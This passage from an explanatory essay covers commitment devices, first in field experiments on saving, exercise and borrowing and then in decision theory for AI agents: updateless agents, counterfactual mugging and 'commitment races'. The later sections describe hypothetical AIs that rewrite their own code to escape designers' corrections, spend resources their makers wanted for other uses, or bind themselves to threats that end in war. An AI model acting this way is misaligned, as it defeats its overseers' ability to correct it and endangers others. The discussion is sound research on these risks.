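The default rate John found is not unusual. She compared it with the results of earlier studies, including several that economists often cite as successes. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested the same withdrawal-restricted account elsewhere in the Philippines. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) let data-entry workers in India set a daily target and halved their pay if they missed it.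 Schilbach (2019) let people make a payment conditional on passing an alcohol test. Bai and colleagues (2021) sold prepaid doctor's visits to people in India with high blood pressure.

| Study | Take-up | Follow-through among takers |
|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues, savings | 28% | 10% of those with a goal amount reached it within a year |
| Giné and colleagues, smoking | 11% | 34% passed the nicotine test |
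| Bai and colleagues, doctor's visits | 14% | 34% attended at least one visit |
| John, instalment account | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| Schilbach, alcohol | 49% when free, 32% when costly | 63% passed the test |
| Kaur and colleagues, data entry | 36% | 97% met the target |

A commitment can help on average even when many people don't follow through. Ashraf and colleagues' account increased savings by 81 per cent, even though half of the clients made no deposit after the first. Offering smokers Giné and colleagues' contract raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, although two thirds of those who signed failed the test and lost 277 pesos on average. Schilbach's payments reduced heavy daytime drinking. Follow-through can also understate the gains, because some people who miss a target still benefit from trying, as when a smoker cuts down without quitting.

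The contracts in Bai and colleagues' trial are harder to defend, because buyers benefit from a prepaid visit only if they go. Two thirds of the buyers never went, and lost between 90 and 135 rupees. Bai and colleagues concluded that many participants were partially naive and that the contracts probably harmed them.

The workers in Kaur and colleagues' study are the exception. The experimenters had fixed the penalty at a high level, and the workers chose cautious targets. In *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, Branch and Mosenkis think the workers used the contracts to keep themselves from going home early, not to produce more than before. They suggest that commitments may be better at helping people maintain a standard they already meet than at helping them reach a new one.

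A few trials followed people for longer. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, paid workers at a large American company to use its gym. The payments alone had little lasting effect, but attendance stayed higher among workers who could also sign a commitment contract. *Physical activity after commitment lotteries* reports on lotteries at six company gyms, where winners could collect their prize only if they had gone to the gym often enough. After a year, a group with an additional long-term lottery still went more often than the control group, though less often than during the programme. A group with only weekly lotteries no longer went more often than the control group. These lotteries offered prizes as well as pressure, so they are not pure commitments.

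Contracts without money at stake have a weaker record. *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change in adults*, a systematic review, identified three studies that compared such contracts with minimal support and measured physical activity within six months. The two studies whose contracts set activity goals found no increase in activity.

### Contracts to exercise more, and less

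Economists often treat demand for commitment as a sign that people know they are inconsistent. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the only reason to choose it is to pressure oneself to go.

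Almost half of the members (49 per cent) chose the 12-visit contract, while 64 per cent chose a contract with a target of 8 visits and 32 per cent chose one with a target of 16. Carrera and colleagues also gave the 12-visit contract to a random group that included people who hadn't wanted it. Attendance rose by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted the contract and by 4.0 among those who hadn't.

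But Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that paid members $80 only if they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent chose these contracts. Nearly half of the people who committed to going at least a certain number of times also committed to going fewer times than that, which no theory of self-control can explain.

Carrera and colleagues think people find such contracts hard to value and make random errors, or that some like to say yes to an offer. Inattention doesn't seem to be the cause. Only 3.5 per cent of the members failed an attention check, and those who expected to go often rated themselves, correctly, as more likely to meet the "more" target and less likely to meet the "fewer" one.

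Random errors don't cancel out when few people want an option. Suppose 5 per cent of people want a contract and each person has a 10 per cent chance of making the wrong choice. Then 14 per cent will choose the contract (0.05 · 0.9 + 0.95 · 0.1), and more than two thirds of them will have chosen it by mistake.

### Why few people should want a penalty

There is a theoretical reason to suspect that many people who accept commitments are mistaken. Laibson argued in 2015 that demand for commitment should be low even among people who know they are present-biased, because their circumstances vary and they would often have to pay the penalty when breaking the commitment was the right choice. Carrera and colleagues extended his numerical examples to a general result.

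Suppose the effort of going to the gym on a given day is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a visit brings a later benefit of 0.8. A member planning in advance would want to go whenever the effort is below 0.8. On the day, if her β is 0.8, she goes only when the effort is below 0.64. She therefore stays at home on 16 per cent of days when she should have gone, but those visits would have brought an average net benefit of only 0.08. The bias reduces her average net benefit by about 0.013 per day.

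A penalty of 0.2 for staying at home, payable later, would correct this exactly, because she would then go whenever the effort was below 0.8 · (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. But she would still pay the penalty on the 20 per cent of days when the effort is above 0.8 and she is right to stay at home. That would cost her an average of 0.04 per day, three times as much as she gains. Carrera and colleagues show that in this setting nobody with a β of 0.8 or higher should want a penalty of any size.

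A more biased member can gain, but only from a severe penalty. With a β of 0.5, any penalty below about 1.07 leaves her worse off than no penalty. A penalty of 1.2 makes her go every day, including days when she should stay at home, but still leaves her about 0.06 per day better off. Mild penalties can therefore be a poor compromise even when a planner understands her bias perfectly, as well as when she underestimates it, as in John's trial.

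Demand for commitment tends to fall when it has a price. DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues cite a list of 14 studies of penalty contracts in which take-up ranged from 11 to 73 per cent and averaged 22 per cent. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could settle early on a voucher that protected their privacy or choose later, when a more valuable but more intrusive voucher might tempt them. When committing early had a small cost, 10 per cent paid it, and when waiting had the cost instead, 14.4 per cent paid to keep their options open.

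### How well people know their own bias

Carrera and colleagues also estimated the gym members' bias and how aware members were of it. Members predicted they would go 11.5 times in four weeks without any payment, but they went 7.2 times. To find out what members believed about their self-control, the researchers asked members how much they would pay for a bonus on each visit. Someone who expects to go 8 times and trusts herself should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that, she must also value the extra visits the bonus would lead her to make.

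From these answers, Carrera and colleagues estimated that members had an average β of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. Members recognised only about a third of their bias (0.16 out of 0.45). Few other studies have estimated both numbers. Besides Bai and colleagues, they include Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020), Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019) on quitting smoking, Allcott and colleagues (2022) on payday loans, and Augenblick and Rabin (2019) on unpleasant tasks in a laboratory.

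| Study | Actual β | Believed β | Share of the bias recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.73 | 39% |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.80 | 32% |
| Carrera and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Chaloupka and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.85 | 45% |
| Allcott and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.77 | 88% |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0% |

People underestimated their bias in all of these studies, but by very different amounts. Estimates of β also depend on how researchers measure it. *Temptation* (2024) describes an experiment in which workers divided a workload between two weeks. When each decision had only a 10 per cent chance of taking effect, a common procedure in such experiments, the estimated β was 1.009, which means no bias. When the decision was certain to take effect, the estimate was 0.581. Experiments in which choices only sometimes take effect may therefore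 miss much of the bias.

Carrera and colleagues found that making members more aware of their weakness reduced demand for contracts to exercise more. Demand should have increased if people signed because they knew their weakness. The researchers showed a random half of the members a graph of their past visits. In later rounds, they also told this group that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit per week. The graph and this information together lowered the average believed β from 0.86 to 0.78 and left actual β about the same. Demand fell presumably because members became less confident that they would meet the target.

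### Who pays and who gains

People who took the gym contracts were worse off on average. Carrera and colleagues estimate that, judged by takers' long-run interests, the average loss was $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for the 12-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract. Takers exercised more, but many missed the target and forfeited the $80.

The contracts brought a modest gain for society as a whole. The forfeited money isn't destroyed, so it doesn't count as a social loss, and the health benefits of the additional visits exceeded the effort they required. But a simple subsidy would have done much better. Offering the 12-visit contract added 1.22 visits per person, averaged over all members. Carrera and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $1.90 per visit would have the same effect on attendance and bring a net social gain of $4.39 per person.

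The subsidy does better because it spreads the additional visits more evenly. The contract changes only the behaviour of those who sign it, and they tend to put off their visits until the end of the four weeks, when they have to go on inconvenient days.

These losses and gains come from one gym and depend on a model of its members' preferences. People might choose more carefully when the stakes are larger, and other contracts might suit them better. In 2024, Brodeur repeated the analysis by Carrera and colleagues and the main results held up, so the calculations seem sound.

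### Wanting a commitment and needing one

When people in a trial choose their own commitments, it is hard to tell how a commitment would have affected those who declined. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) measured this with about 4,500 clients of a pawn lender in Mexico City. They typically left gold jewellery as security and could repay whenever they liked within three months. If they didn't repay in full, they lost the jewellery, which was worth more than the loan, along with anything they had already paid. On average, borrowers put their chance of recovering the jewellery at 92 per cent, but 44 per cent of loans ended in default.

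DiTraglia and colleagues gave one random group this standard contract. A second group had to repay in three monthly instalments, with a 2 per cent fee for each late one, and a third group could choose between the two contracts. Compulsory instalments reduced defaults by 7.7 percentage points and the average cost of borrowing by 19 per cent. Yet only 11 per cent of borrowers in the third group chose instalments.

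Comparing the compulsory and choice groups shows how instalments affect the other 89 per cent of borrowers, who pay in instalments only when required to. The 11 per cent who choose instalments pay that way in both groups, so any difference in average cost between the groups must come from the 89 per cent. Dividing that difference by 0.89 gives the average effect on them. Instalments saved them 192 pesos on average, slightly more than they saved borrowers overall. DiTraglia and colleagues found no evidence that borrowers who chose instalments gained more from them than those who refused.

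Impatience can't plausibly explain the refusals, since that would require discount rates above 1,000 per cent. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect overconfidence, because borrowers who are sure they will repay see no use for a tool that prevents default. But they couldn't confirm this, because their measures of overconfidence and present bias didn't predict who chose instalments.

Allcott and colleagues found the opposite mismatch among American payday borrowers, who valued an incentive to avoid further loans, although it helped them less than they expected. These borrowers predicted their own borrowing fairly well, underestimating how often they would borrow again by 4 percentage points.

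Other studies disagree about whether inconsistent people are more likely to seek commitment. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) found that they are, but 59 per cent of participants accepted a commitment while only 33 per cent showed a present bias. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019) found that the most inconsistent people wanted commitment least. In the laboratory tasks of *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people who often committed to an effortful option also tended to commit to waiting for a reward. Their choices were more in line with a desire to increase their motivation than with a fear that their willpower would fail.

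Whether a person chooses to bind herself is therefore weak evidence of whether she needs to. An average gain is not much better as a guide for an individual, since most of the instalment clients in John's study defaulted on a contract that raised average savings. People's choices may be more informative once they have experience with a contract. Among the data-entry workers in Kaur and colleagues' study, the more inconsistent ones were more likely to choose the contracts, but only after using them repeatedly.

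## What goes wrong when the earlier beliefs were mistaken?

The savers in the Philippines who misjudged themselves typically lost about a day's wage, and their contracts ended within six months. An updateless agent's commitment has no end date. The agent judges every act by the same prior, however much it has learned since, so an error in that prior can keep causing losses for as long as the agent runs.

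An agent that updates on evidence usually recovers from a poor prior. Suppose it starts by giving the truth a probability of 1 per cent, and each observation is three times as likely under the true hypothesis as under its rival. After five observations it gives the truth about 71 per cent, and after ten about 99.8 per cent. This works only if the prior gives the truth some probability and the agent acts in ways that produce the evidence. An agent that wrongly believes it would lose $10 by opening a certain box may never open it, and so never learn that the box contains $10.

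An updateless agent also responds to evidence in ordinary cases, as the program that predicted the balls from the urn did. The trouble starts when what happens in another possible world depends on what the agent does in this one. Call the actual world A and the other world B, and suppose that an act costs the agent *c* in A and gains it *g* in B. An updateless agent performs the act if

P(B) · g > P(A) · c,

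where P is the prior. An updating agent that has observed *o* uses P(B | o) and P(A | o) instead. As evidence for A builds up, P(B | o) shrinks towards zero and the updating agent stops paying. The updateless agent's sum never changes. If the gain is 100 times the cost, a prior probability of 1 per cent for B is enough to keep it paying for ever.

### Paying on the same coin every week

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a weekly version of counterfactual mugging. After the agent pays $100, the stranger returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, he would have given the agent $10,000 every week that he predicted it would have paid.

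Each weekly payment has an expected value of 0.5 · (−100) + 0.5 · 10,000 = $4,950 under the prior. This value never changes, because the prior still puts the coin at even odds. If the agent discounts by a factor of 0.99 per week, always paying is worth $495,000 ex ante and always refusing is worth nothing. The agent therefore pays forever, although in the actual world this brings in nothing and costs it the equivalent of $10,000 at the start.

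Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth, but that feeling doesn't show that the agent has made an error. One commenter compared the case to a single mugging in which the stranger asks for a recurring payment, and others said they would happily keep paying. These commenters seem to be right if the coin was fair and the stranger is honest, since repeating the offer multiplies the cost and the gain equally. Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition.

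His second version replaces the coin with a binary digit of π, as in the mathematical mugging described earlier, and the stranger uses the same digit every week. Suppose the stranger asks the agent to pay if the digit is 0, and the agent would have gained if it were 1. An agent that is updateless about mathematics keeps paying even after calculating that the digit is 0.

An early error about mathematics can make this much more expensive. If the agent had started out 90 per cent confident that the digit was 1, it would have been willing to pay up to $90,000 a week for the chance of $10,000, both before and after the calculation. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, an essay on the same problem, objects that such an agent may follow a stupid strategy for ever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

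Readers of Demski's post disagreed about where to stop. One would pay on every coin flip but leaned towards never paying when the bet is on a digit of π, because a different digit would contradict other things he knows. Another suggested that the agent stop on the day it would have worked out the digit if the stranger had never come. Demski finds the offer more compelling when the digit is very far into π than when it is near the start.

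### Lizard World

The stranger's coin was fair, but an agent's prior can also be mistaken. In another of Demski's examples, the prior gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of being in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they richly reward any agent whose policy matches an updating agent's, including how it would act on Earth. The agent then finds itself on Earth, sees no lizards, and meets the stranger with the coin. If the lizards' reward is large enough, the agent refuses to pay him, even though it is certain that it will never receive that reward.

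The single mugging from earlier was worth $450. If *p* is the prior probability of Lizard World and *R* is the lizards' reward, the agent refuses when *p* · *R* > (1 − *p*) · 450. The reward must exceed $450 if *p* is one half, and about $450,000 if *p* is one in a thousand. A low prior therefore protects the agent only if the rewards in its stranger hypotheses grow more slowly than their probabilities fall.

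An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging only if nothing else in its prior outweighs the stranger's offer. Researchers often leave this condition unstated. In a thought experiment it holds by stipulation, but a real agent has to learn what situation it is in. To do that, it needs a broad prior, which gives some weight to many odd worlds.

One commenter objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem. An updating agent might start out convinced that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward it after death for not eating apples, and then avoid apples all its life. Demski agreed, but thought the problem is worse for updateless agents. An updating agent can lower the probability of such a god in response to evidence, and its designers can give it feedback when its estimates of value look absurd. Neither remedy helps with the lizards, because an updateless agent gives them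 their original weight whatever it sees. A prior that favours simple hypotheses may not help much either, since a world of lizards who reward updating everywhere could be simple to describe.

Another commenter pointed out that the prior should also contain worlds that punish what the lizards reward. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he doubted that all these effects would cancel out. He still expects that an updateless agent with a carelessly chosen broad prior would often be influenced more by other possible worlds than by what it knows about its own. A third commenter would leave the lizards out because the agent could use its computing power to consider more likely worlds instead. That seems sensible for an agent with little time, but it doesn't protect the agent once it has enough computing power to consider the lizards too.

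### Two conditions for learning

Demski states two conditions that would rule out such behaviour. Let P_0 be the agent's prior, and let P_n be that prior after updating on the first *n* pieces of information the agent actually receives.

- *Learning-UDT*: for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to P_n, as those of an updateless agent with the prior P_n would.
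- *Eventual learning*: at each time *t*, the agent acts as an updateless agent with the prior P_f(t), where P_t would be its beliefs after updating on everything it has observed by *t*, and f(t) increases without bound.

Learning-UDT includes the case *n* = 0, so the agent must eventually do what is best according to both its original prior and its later beliefs. That is possible only if the same acts are eventually best according to P_0, P_1 and the rest. This never happens in the repeated mugging, because paying every week is best according to P_0, while refusing every week is best according to any P_n that includes the result of the toss. Learning-UDT therefore requires a prior under which other worlds eventually stop affecting what the agent should do.

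Eventual learning does not require this of the prior, because later beliefs replace it. Suppose f(t) is *t*/10, rounded down, so in week 50 the agent acts on what it knew in week 5. If it learns the result of the toss in the first week, it pays for nine weeks, $900 in all, and refuses from the tenth week on. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have collected its $10,000 only in those nine weeks.

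If the stranger tosses a new coin every week, the same agent keeps paying, because it never acts on beliefs that include the current week's toss. This is roughly the behaviour Demski wants. But eventual learning alone doesn't guarantee it, since f(t) = *t* also satisfies that condition, and an agent using it updates on everything and never pays.

Demski uses eventual learning to show that updatelessness can conflict with learning, but he doesn't insist that a rational agent must satisfy it. He leaves open which rich priors would make updatelessness and learning compatible. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in a comment that no agent could be perfectly updateless and also learn. She compared the conflict to the problem of traps (mistakes that can't be undone), because an agent that relies on its prior to avoid every possible trap will never discover which of them were safe.

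### Is a reason in the prior a good reason?

Demski has an imaginary opponent defend updatelessness. The opponent argues that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own world only when it expects a larger gain in another. Eventual learning requires the agent to ignore that gain once the agent is old enough, so the agent would want to rewrite itself to prevent the change. The agent could instead have a prior that excludes lasting links between worlds, but this would be self-deception unless no such links exist.

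Demski answers that a "prior reason" isn't the same as a good reason. He agrees that if the prior is trustworthy, being updateless is best whenever updating is, and in some other cases. But he thinks an agent with a broad prior can often see that the prior isn't trustworthy. In 2024 he also questioned whether an updateless agent would choose not to modify itself, since he knew of no theorem showing this. The results he and his colleagues published the next year partly fill that gap, but they compare policies using the agent's own prior, so they can't show that the prior is trustworthy.

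The opponent replies that an agent must trust its prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give. He cites a result by Ben Levinstein that an agent that rates beliefs by how useful they will be for its later decisions tends to rate its own highest. Demski points out that this result holds only for alternative beliefs the agent can write down in full. Alice can consistently think that Bob's beliefs are better than hers because he has seen more, or that her own beliefs will be better next year, without knowing what those beliefs are.

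The opponent can reply that Alice can treat Bob's beliefs as another observation and plan in advance how to respond to whatever they turn out to be. But to do this for her own future beliefs, she would need to represent every state of mind she might later reach, and each may be at least as large as her current one. This seems to be the more serious obstacle for an agent that expects to become much more capable.

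Demski then asks what prior people should give an AI if they already knew exactly what to value. The opponent would give it the people's own prior, but people can't write that prior down. Suppose they have narrowed it to two candidates and the AI could work out which is right, but acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic, judged by the correct one. They would want the AI to update on which candidate is correct. Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, since they too are still working out which prior they should use.

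The commenter cousin_it doubted that this requires any departure from updatelessness. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An updateless agent with enough time does the calculation and opens the right envelope. Without enough time, it opens neither, because choosing at random would lose $4,950 on average.

Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis concerns only the world where it is true. He imagined an AI that gives equal probability to two hypotheses, one that puppies are what matters and the other that rainbows are. The AI will later learn which is true. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter. But the puppy hypothesis might also imply that puppies matter in the world where the rainbow hypothesis is true,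 and vice versa. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors".

| Policy | Ex ante value if each hypothesis concerns only its own world | Ex ante value if each hypothesis concerns both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies where puppies matter, rainbows where rainbows matter | 95 | 95 |

In the first case, the updateless AI produces whatever it learns is valuable. In the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. Cousin_it wasn't sure that such hypotheses make sense. Demski replied that perhaps they don't, but a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to rule out without learning. So cousin_it is right that an updateless agent can learn from a well-chosen prior, but someone still has to choose that prior well.

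Demski also sketches a way to limit how much the agent gives up in one possible world to benefit another. The agent treats its choice as a bargain between the worlds and maximises the product of its final wealth in each, instead of the average. Suppose the agent has $500 and the stranger will make the weekly offer five times.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth in the world that gains | Wealth in the world that pays | Product |
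|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, whereas an agent that maximised the average would pay all five times. Demski acknowledges a gap in this account, which is that the world where the agent pays gets nothing in return, so that world has no reason to join the bargain unless the mugging is part of a larger deal.

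### What designers should want

The people who build an agent have a more practical reason not to make it updateless too early. They already know a lot about the world it will run in, and an agent that acts on a broad prior ignores much of that knowledge. Whenever it gives something up for the sake of a world its makers know isn't theirs, they take the loss and get nothing in return.

An updating agent that rewrites itself to be updateless has no reason to discard what it already knows. It would want to keep its current beliefs and stop updating only on later observations. So the usual argument for building in updatelessness, that an updating agent would rewrite itself this way anyway, gives designers no reason to make an agent updateless from the start. They should want it to keep updating at least until it knows more than they do.

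*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about how far back an agent's commitments should reach. The strictest view goes back to before the agent existed, in case someone read its code when deciding whether to create it. An agent reasoning from that point would know only what pure reason can establish about the universe, and the essay argues that probably no prior short of near-perfect knowledge would be safe. A milder view starts once the agent knows the basic facts about its world. The agent can't think through every useful commitment then, so it makes them retroactively as it discovers them.

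An agent that is too updateless too early might never become capable, because it would keep sacrificing performance in the actual world for the sake of imaginary ones. If its prior were lucky enough for it to become powerful anyway, the result would be worse for its makers, because it would keep using resources they wanted for the actual world to benefit imaginary ones. Ordinary Bayesian agents with different reasonable priors tend to agree as they see more of the same evidence, but an updateless agent can keep acting on its initial disagreements with its makers even after it has seen all the evidence they have.

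Defenders can reply that the fault lies in the prior. If designers gave the agent exactly their own current beliefs, it would make only sacrifices they would endorse. This reply is good in principle, and it suggests that a person who wants to become updateless should start from her current beliefs. But designers would have to write down their beliefs, including how much weight they give to possibilities they have hardly considered, and any mistakes would be permanent.

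The stronger reply is that an updating agent may commit itself too late to affect a forecast, as described earlier. The essay accepts that such an agent may lose something around the time of its creation, but otherwise expects it to do about as well as an updateless one if it commits itself as it learns. Humans seem to have lost little by growing up before they could make such commitments. An AI whose code others can read may lose more, so its designers have to weigh the forecasts they expect others to make about it against the errors they might build into it. The comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* similarly say that an AI that updates too little may give control to entities that people don't think exist, while one that updates too much may miss chances to cooperate with agents elsewhere.

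Starting with an updating agent isn't enough, because it might rewrite itself in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing. The essay compares allowing this to handing "a newborn agent a screwdriver". Designers could withhold the ability to self-modify until the agent is about as knowledgeable as they are. They could also try to give it a prior that makes nearly all early commitments look unattractive, or make it leave changes to its code to them. The essay doesn't claim to have a method for constructing such a prior. It does argue that starting with an updating agent should have one modest advantage. The agent may need to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should rewrite itself, and it can then use what it has learned.

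### Letting a slow learner set the policy

One compromise is to split the agent into a slow process that chooses policies and a fast one that carries them out. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, builds this from a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting rough beliefs to select a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how the agent acts on the better beliefs.

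If the stranger bets on a digit of π that is too hard for the short run to compute, the slow process still assigns both values equal probability. It therefore selects a policy of paying, and the agent pays even after the long run has found the digit. The division also helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. An agent that works out the prediction first will take both boxes, and the predictor can foresee this. The slow process selects a policy of taking only the closed box, because it chooses before it knows the prediction and the predictor can follow its reasoning.

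The slow process also keeps learning. In Demski's construction, it gets more time as the agent moves on to later problems, so it can correct its early mistakes. Such an agent might pay the weekly stranger for a long time and then stop, like the agent above that paid for nine weeks and then refused.

But someone has to decide how slowly the slow process should learn. If it learns more slowly, it will pay on easier digits, but it will take longer to arrive at sensible policies and will give serious weight to crazier possibilities in the meantime. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) adds that logical induction theory guarantees almost nothing about beliefs after a short run. The early beliefs would at least have to reflect how unreliable they are, so that the slow process would wait before choosing.

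In the comments on the 2017 post, Richard Ngo suggested that a still earlier stage could decide how to use the slow process. Martín Soto thought that extra stages might help in particular cases, but that the earliest stage would make sillier decisions and the trade-off would remain. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide how to respond to each as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the agent's beliefs wouldn't yet be good enough for it to recognise them. Soto concluded that no general rule can pick the right moment, because such a rule would require knowing in advance which facts the agent should learn from. He would look instead at the priors people actually have and the world they live in.

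Some mistaken beliefs may persist no matter how slowly the agent sets its policy. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. If the agent starts out believing that crossing is dangerous, it crosses only as an experiment, and the explosions confirm its belief. Demski sketched a proof that even an agent with a good prior would eventually convince itself not to cross, and that slowing the policy-setting process would only postpone this. Paul Christiano doubted the proof, and Demski agreed that it needed more careful checking.

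The compromise also brings back the inconsistency that updatelessness was meant to remove. In the ninth week of the repeated mugging, the agent that lags behind its evidence still acts on its original prior. Under that prior, all the later payments together are worth about $490,000. If the agent foresees that it will refuse to pay from the tenth week on, it has a strong reason to rewrite itself before then so that it keeps paying. Its designers can prevent this by making its code impossible for it to change. They could also use the slow process to set one policy for the agent's whole life, but that policy would keep any errors the process had not yet corrected.

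## Can an agent commit early against rivals and still revise?

An agent that takes its time choosing a policy can lose out to a rival who commits first. The standard illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each can swerve or dare the other to swerve by driving straight on. The table gives the payoffs for one driver, Alice. Her rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

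| | Rival swerves | Rival dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5 | −1 |
| Alice dares | 0 | −10 |

Alice does best to dare if her rival will swerve, and to swerve if he will dare. Suppose she throws her steering wheel out of the window where he can see it. He now has to choose between −1 and −10, so he swerves and she gets 0. Like the general who burns the bridge, she gains because her rival sees her give up an option. If he is blindfolded and she knows it, she has no reason to throw the wheel away.

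### The race to commit

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, pointed out that every party has this incentive at once. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats. Each wants to commit before the others, so each may do so before thinking much about the commitment.

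Suppose that news of a commitment takes a minute to arrive, and Alice thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that her rival has already committed to daring. If she commits now, her expected payoff is −0.3. If she waits, she will have to swerve alone if he has committed, and we assume they will both swerve if he hasn't, so her expected payoff is about −0.52. She therefore commits, and if her rival reasons the same way, they crash. With these payoffs, committing has the higher expected payoff whenever a driver thinks the chance that the other has already committed is below about 5 per cent.

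In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demands unacceptable, and they go to war.

He mentions two well-known rules for fair division that could clash in this way. Suppose a research AI and a factory AI must divide 100 units of computing power. The research AI could use all 100, but the factory AI could use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 units each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of the most they could have gained, so the research AI gets about 66.7 units and the factory AI about 33.3. If each has bound itself to fight for its share under the rule that favours it, their claims add up to about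 116.7 units.

The outcome of such a race depends on how much each agent knows about the other when it commits, so the agent that commits earliest by the clock doesn't necessarily win. If Alice works out that her rival is certain to dare, she has to swerve, and a rival who foresees that she will work this out can safely dare. She might have done better to commit without thinking about him. Soto notes that even a rough guess about what a rival will do can weaken an agent in this way. Demski described two updateless agents in this position as in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

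The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar contest in 1984. He imagined people who can see each other's dispositions, one of whom always carries out his threats. This man can make another his slave by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The slave's best defence is to become someone who visibly ignores threats, since threatening him then achieves nothing. In Parfit's story this works until the master forgets that the slave has changed and threatens him again to get a coconut, and both die when the slave refuses.

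Kokotajlo argues that serious threats and costly fights, which are fairly rare among people, may not be as rare among AIs, because an AI can bind itself by altering its code, whereas people find it hard to commit for life. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, or have little reason to worry about their reputation. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything. He presented the argument tentatively, but in a note added to *The Commitment Races problem* in 2020 he called it one of the most important things to be thinking about.

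### Would capable agents simply coordinate?

Soto argues that updateless agents can still get into these races, though some people expect them not to because a bully can't profit from threatening an agent that won't change its policy. If an updateless agent's prior makes its rivals likely to back down, its best policy is to dare no matter what they do, and two agents with such priors will crash. An agent can avoid the crash by letting its move depend on its rival's, but a rival that knows this will dare.

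Yudkowsky had already replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet a committed rival. Suppose Yudkowsky and another player must divide $10, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing if he refuses, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then average slightly less than $5, which is worse than asking for a fair share. Yudkowsky would agree to a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9, so the other player would again average slightly less than $5.

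A commenter on Soto's post suggested a similar response in Chicken. Alice could offer to let a coin decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each driver. If her rival commits to daring instead, she also dares with a probability slightly above 5 per cent. His average is then just below −0.5, so he would have done better to accept the coin. Alice also does worse against a rival who has already committed, averaging about −1.45 compared with −1 if she always swerved.

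These responses deter only rivals who foresee them. DiGiovanni objected that a rival may have committed early because it thought most others would give in, and may avoid thinking further for fear of weakening its position. Soto added that a rival could punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Even without such punishments, different ideas of fairness would prevent some deals. If the factory AI used Yudkowsky's rule and thought an equal split was fair, it would accept a demand for 66.7 units slightly less than three quarters of the time, and the rest of such meetings would end without a deal. The rule still seems worth adopting, because certain war would be much worse.

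Greater intelligence may help agents coordinate less than one would expect. Soto points out that a more capable AI can beat a human at Go more easily, but not a copy of itself. Likewise, agents that get better at coordinating may also get better at tricking each other. He puts the chance that most superintelligences will coordinate easily below 50 per cent.

Yudkowsky is more optimistic, but he agreed there is "some basic structural issue" that he doesn't know how to resolve. Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, isn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Kokotajlo thinks truly rational AIs would probably handle the problem better than people do, but he worries that the first powerful AIs might not be rational in this sense.

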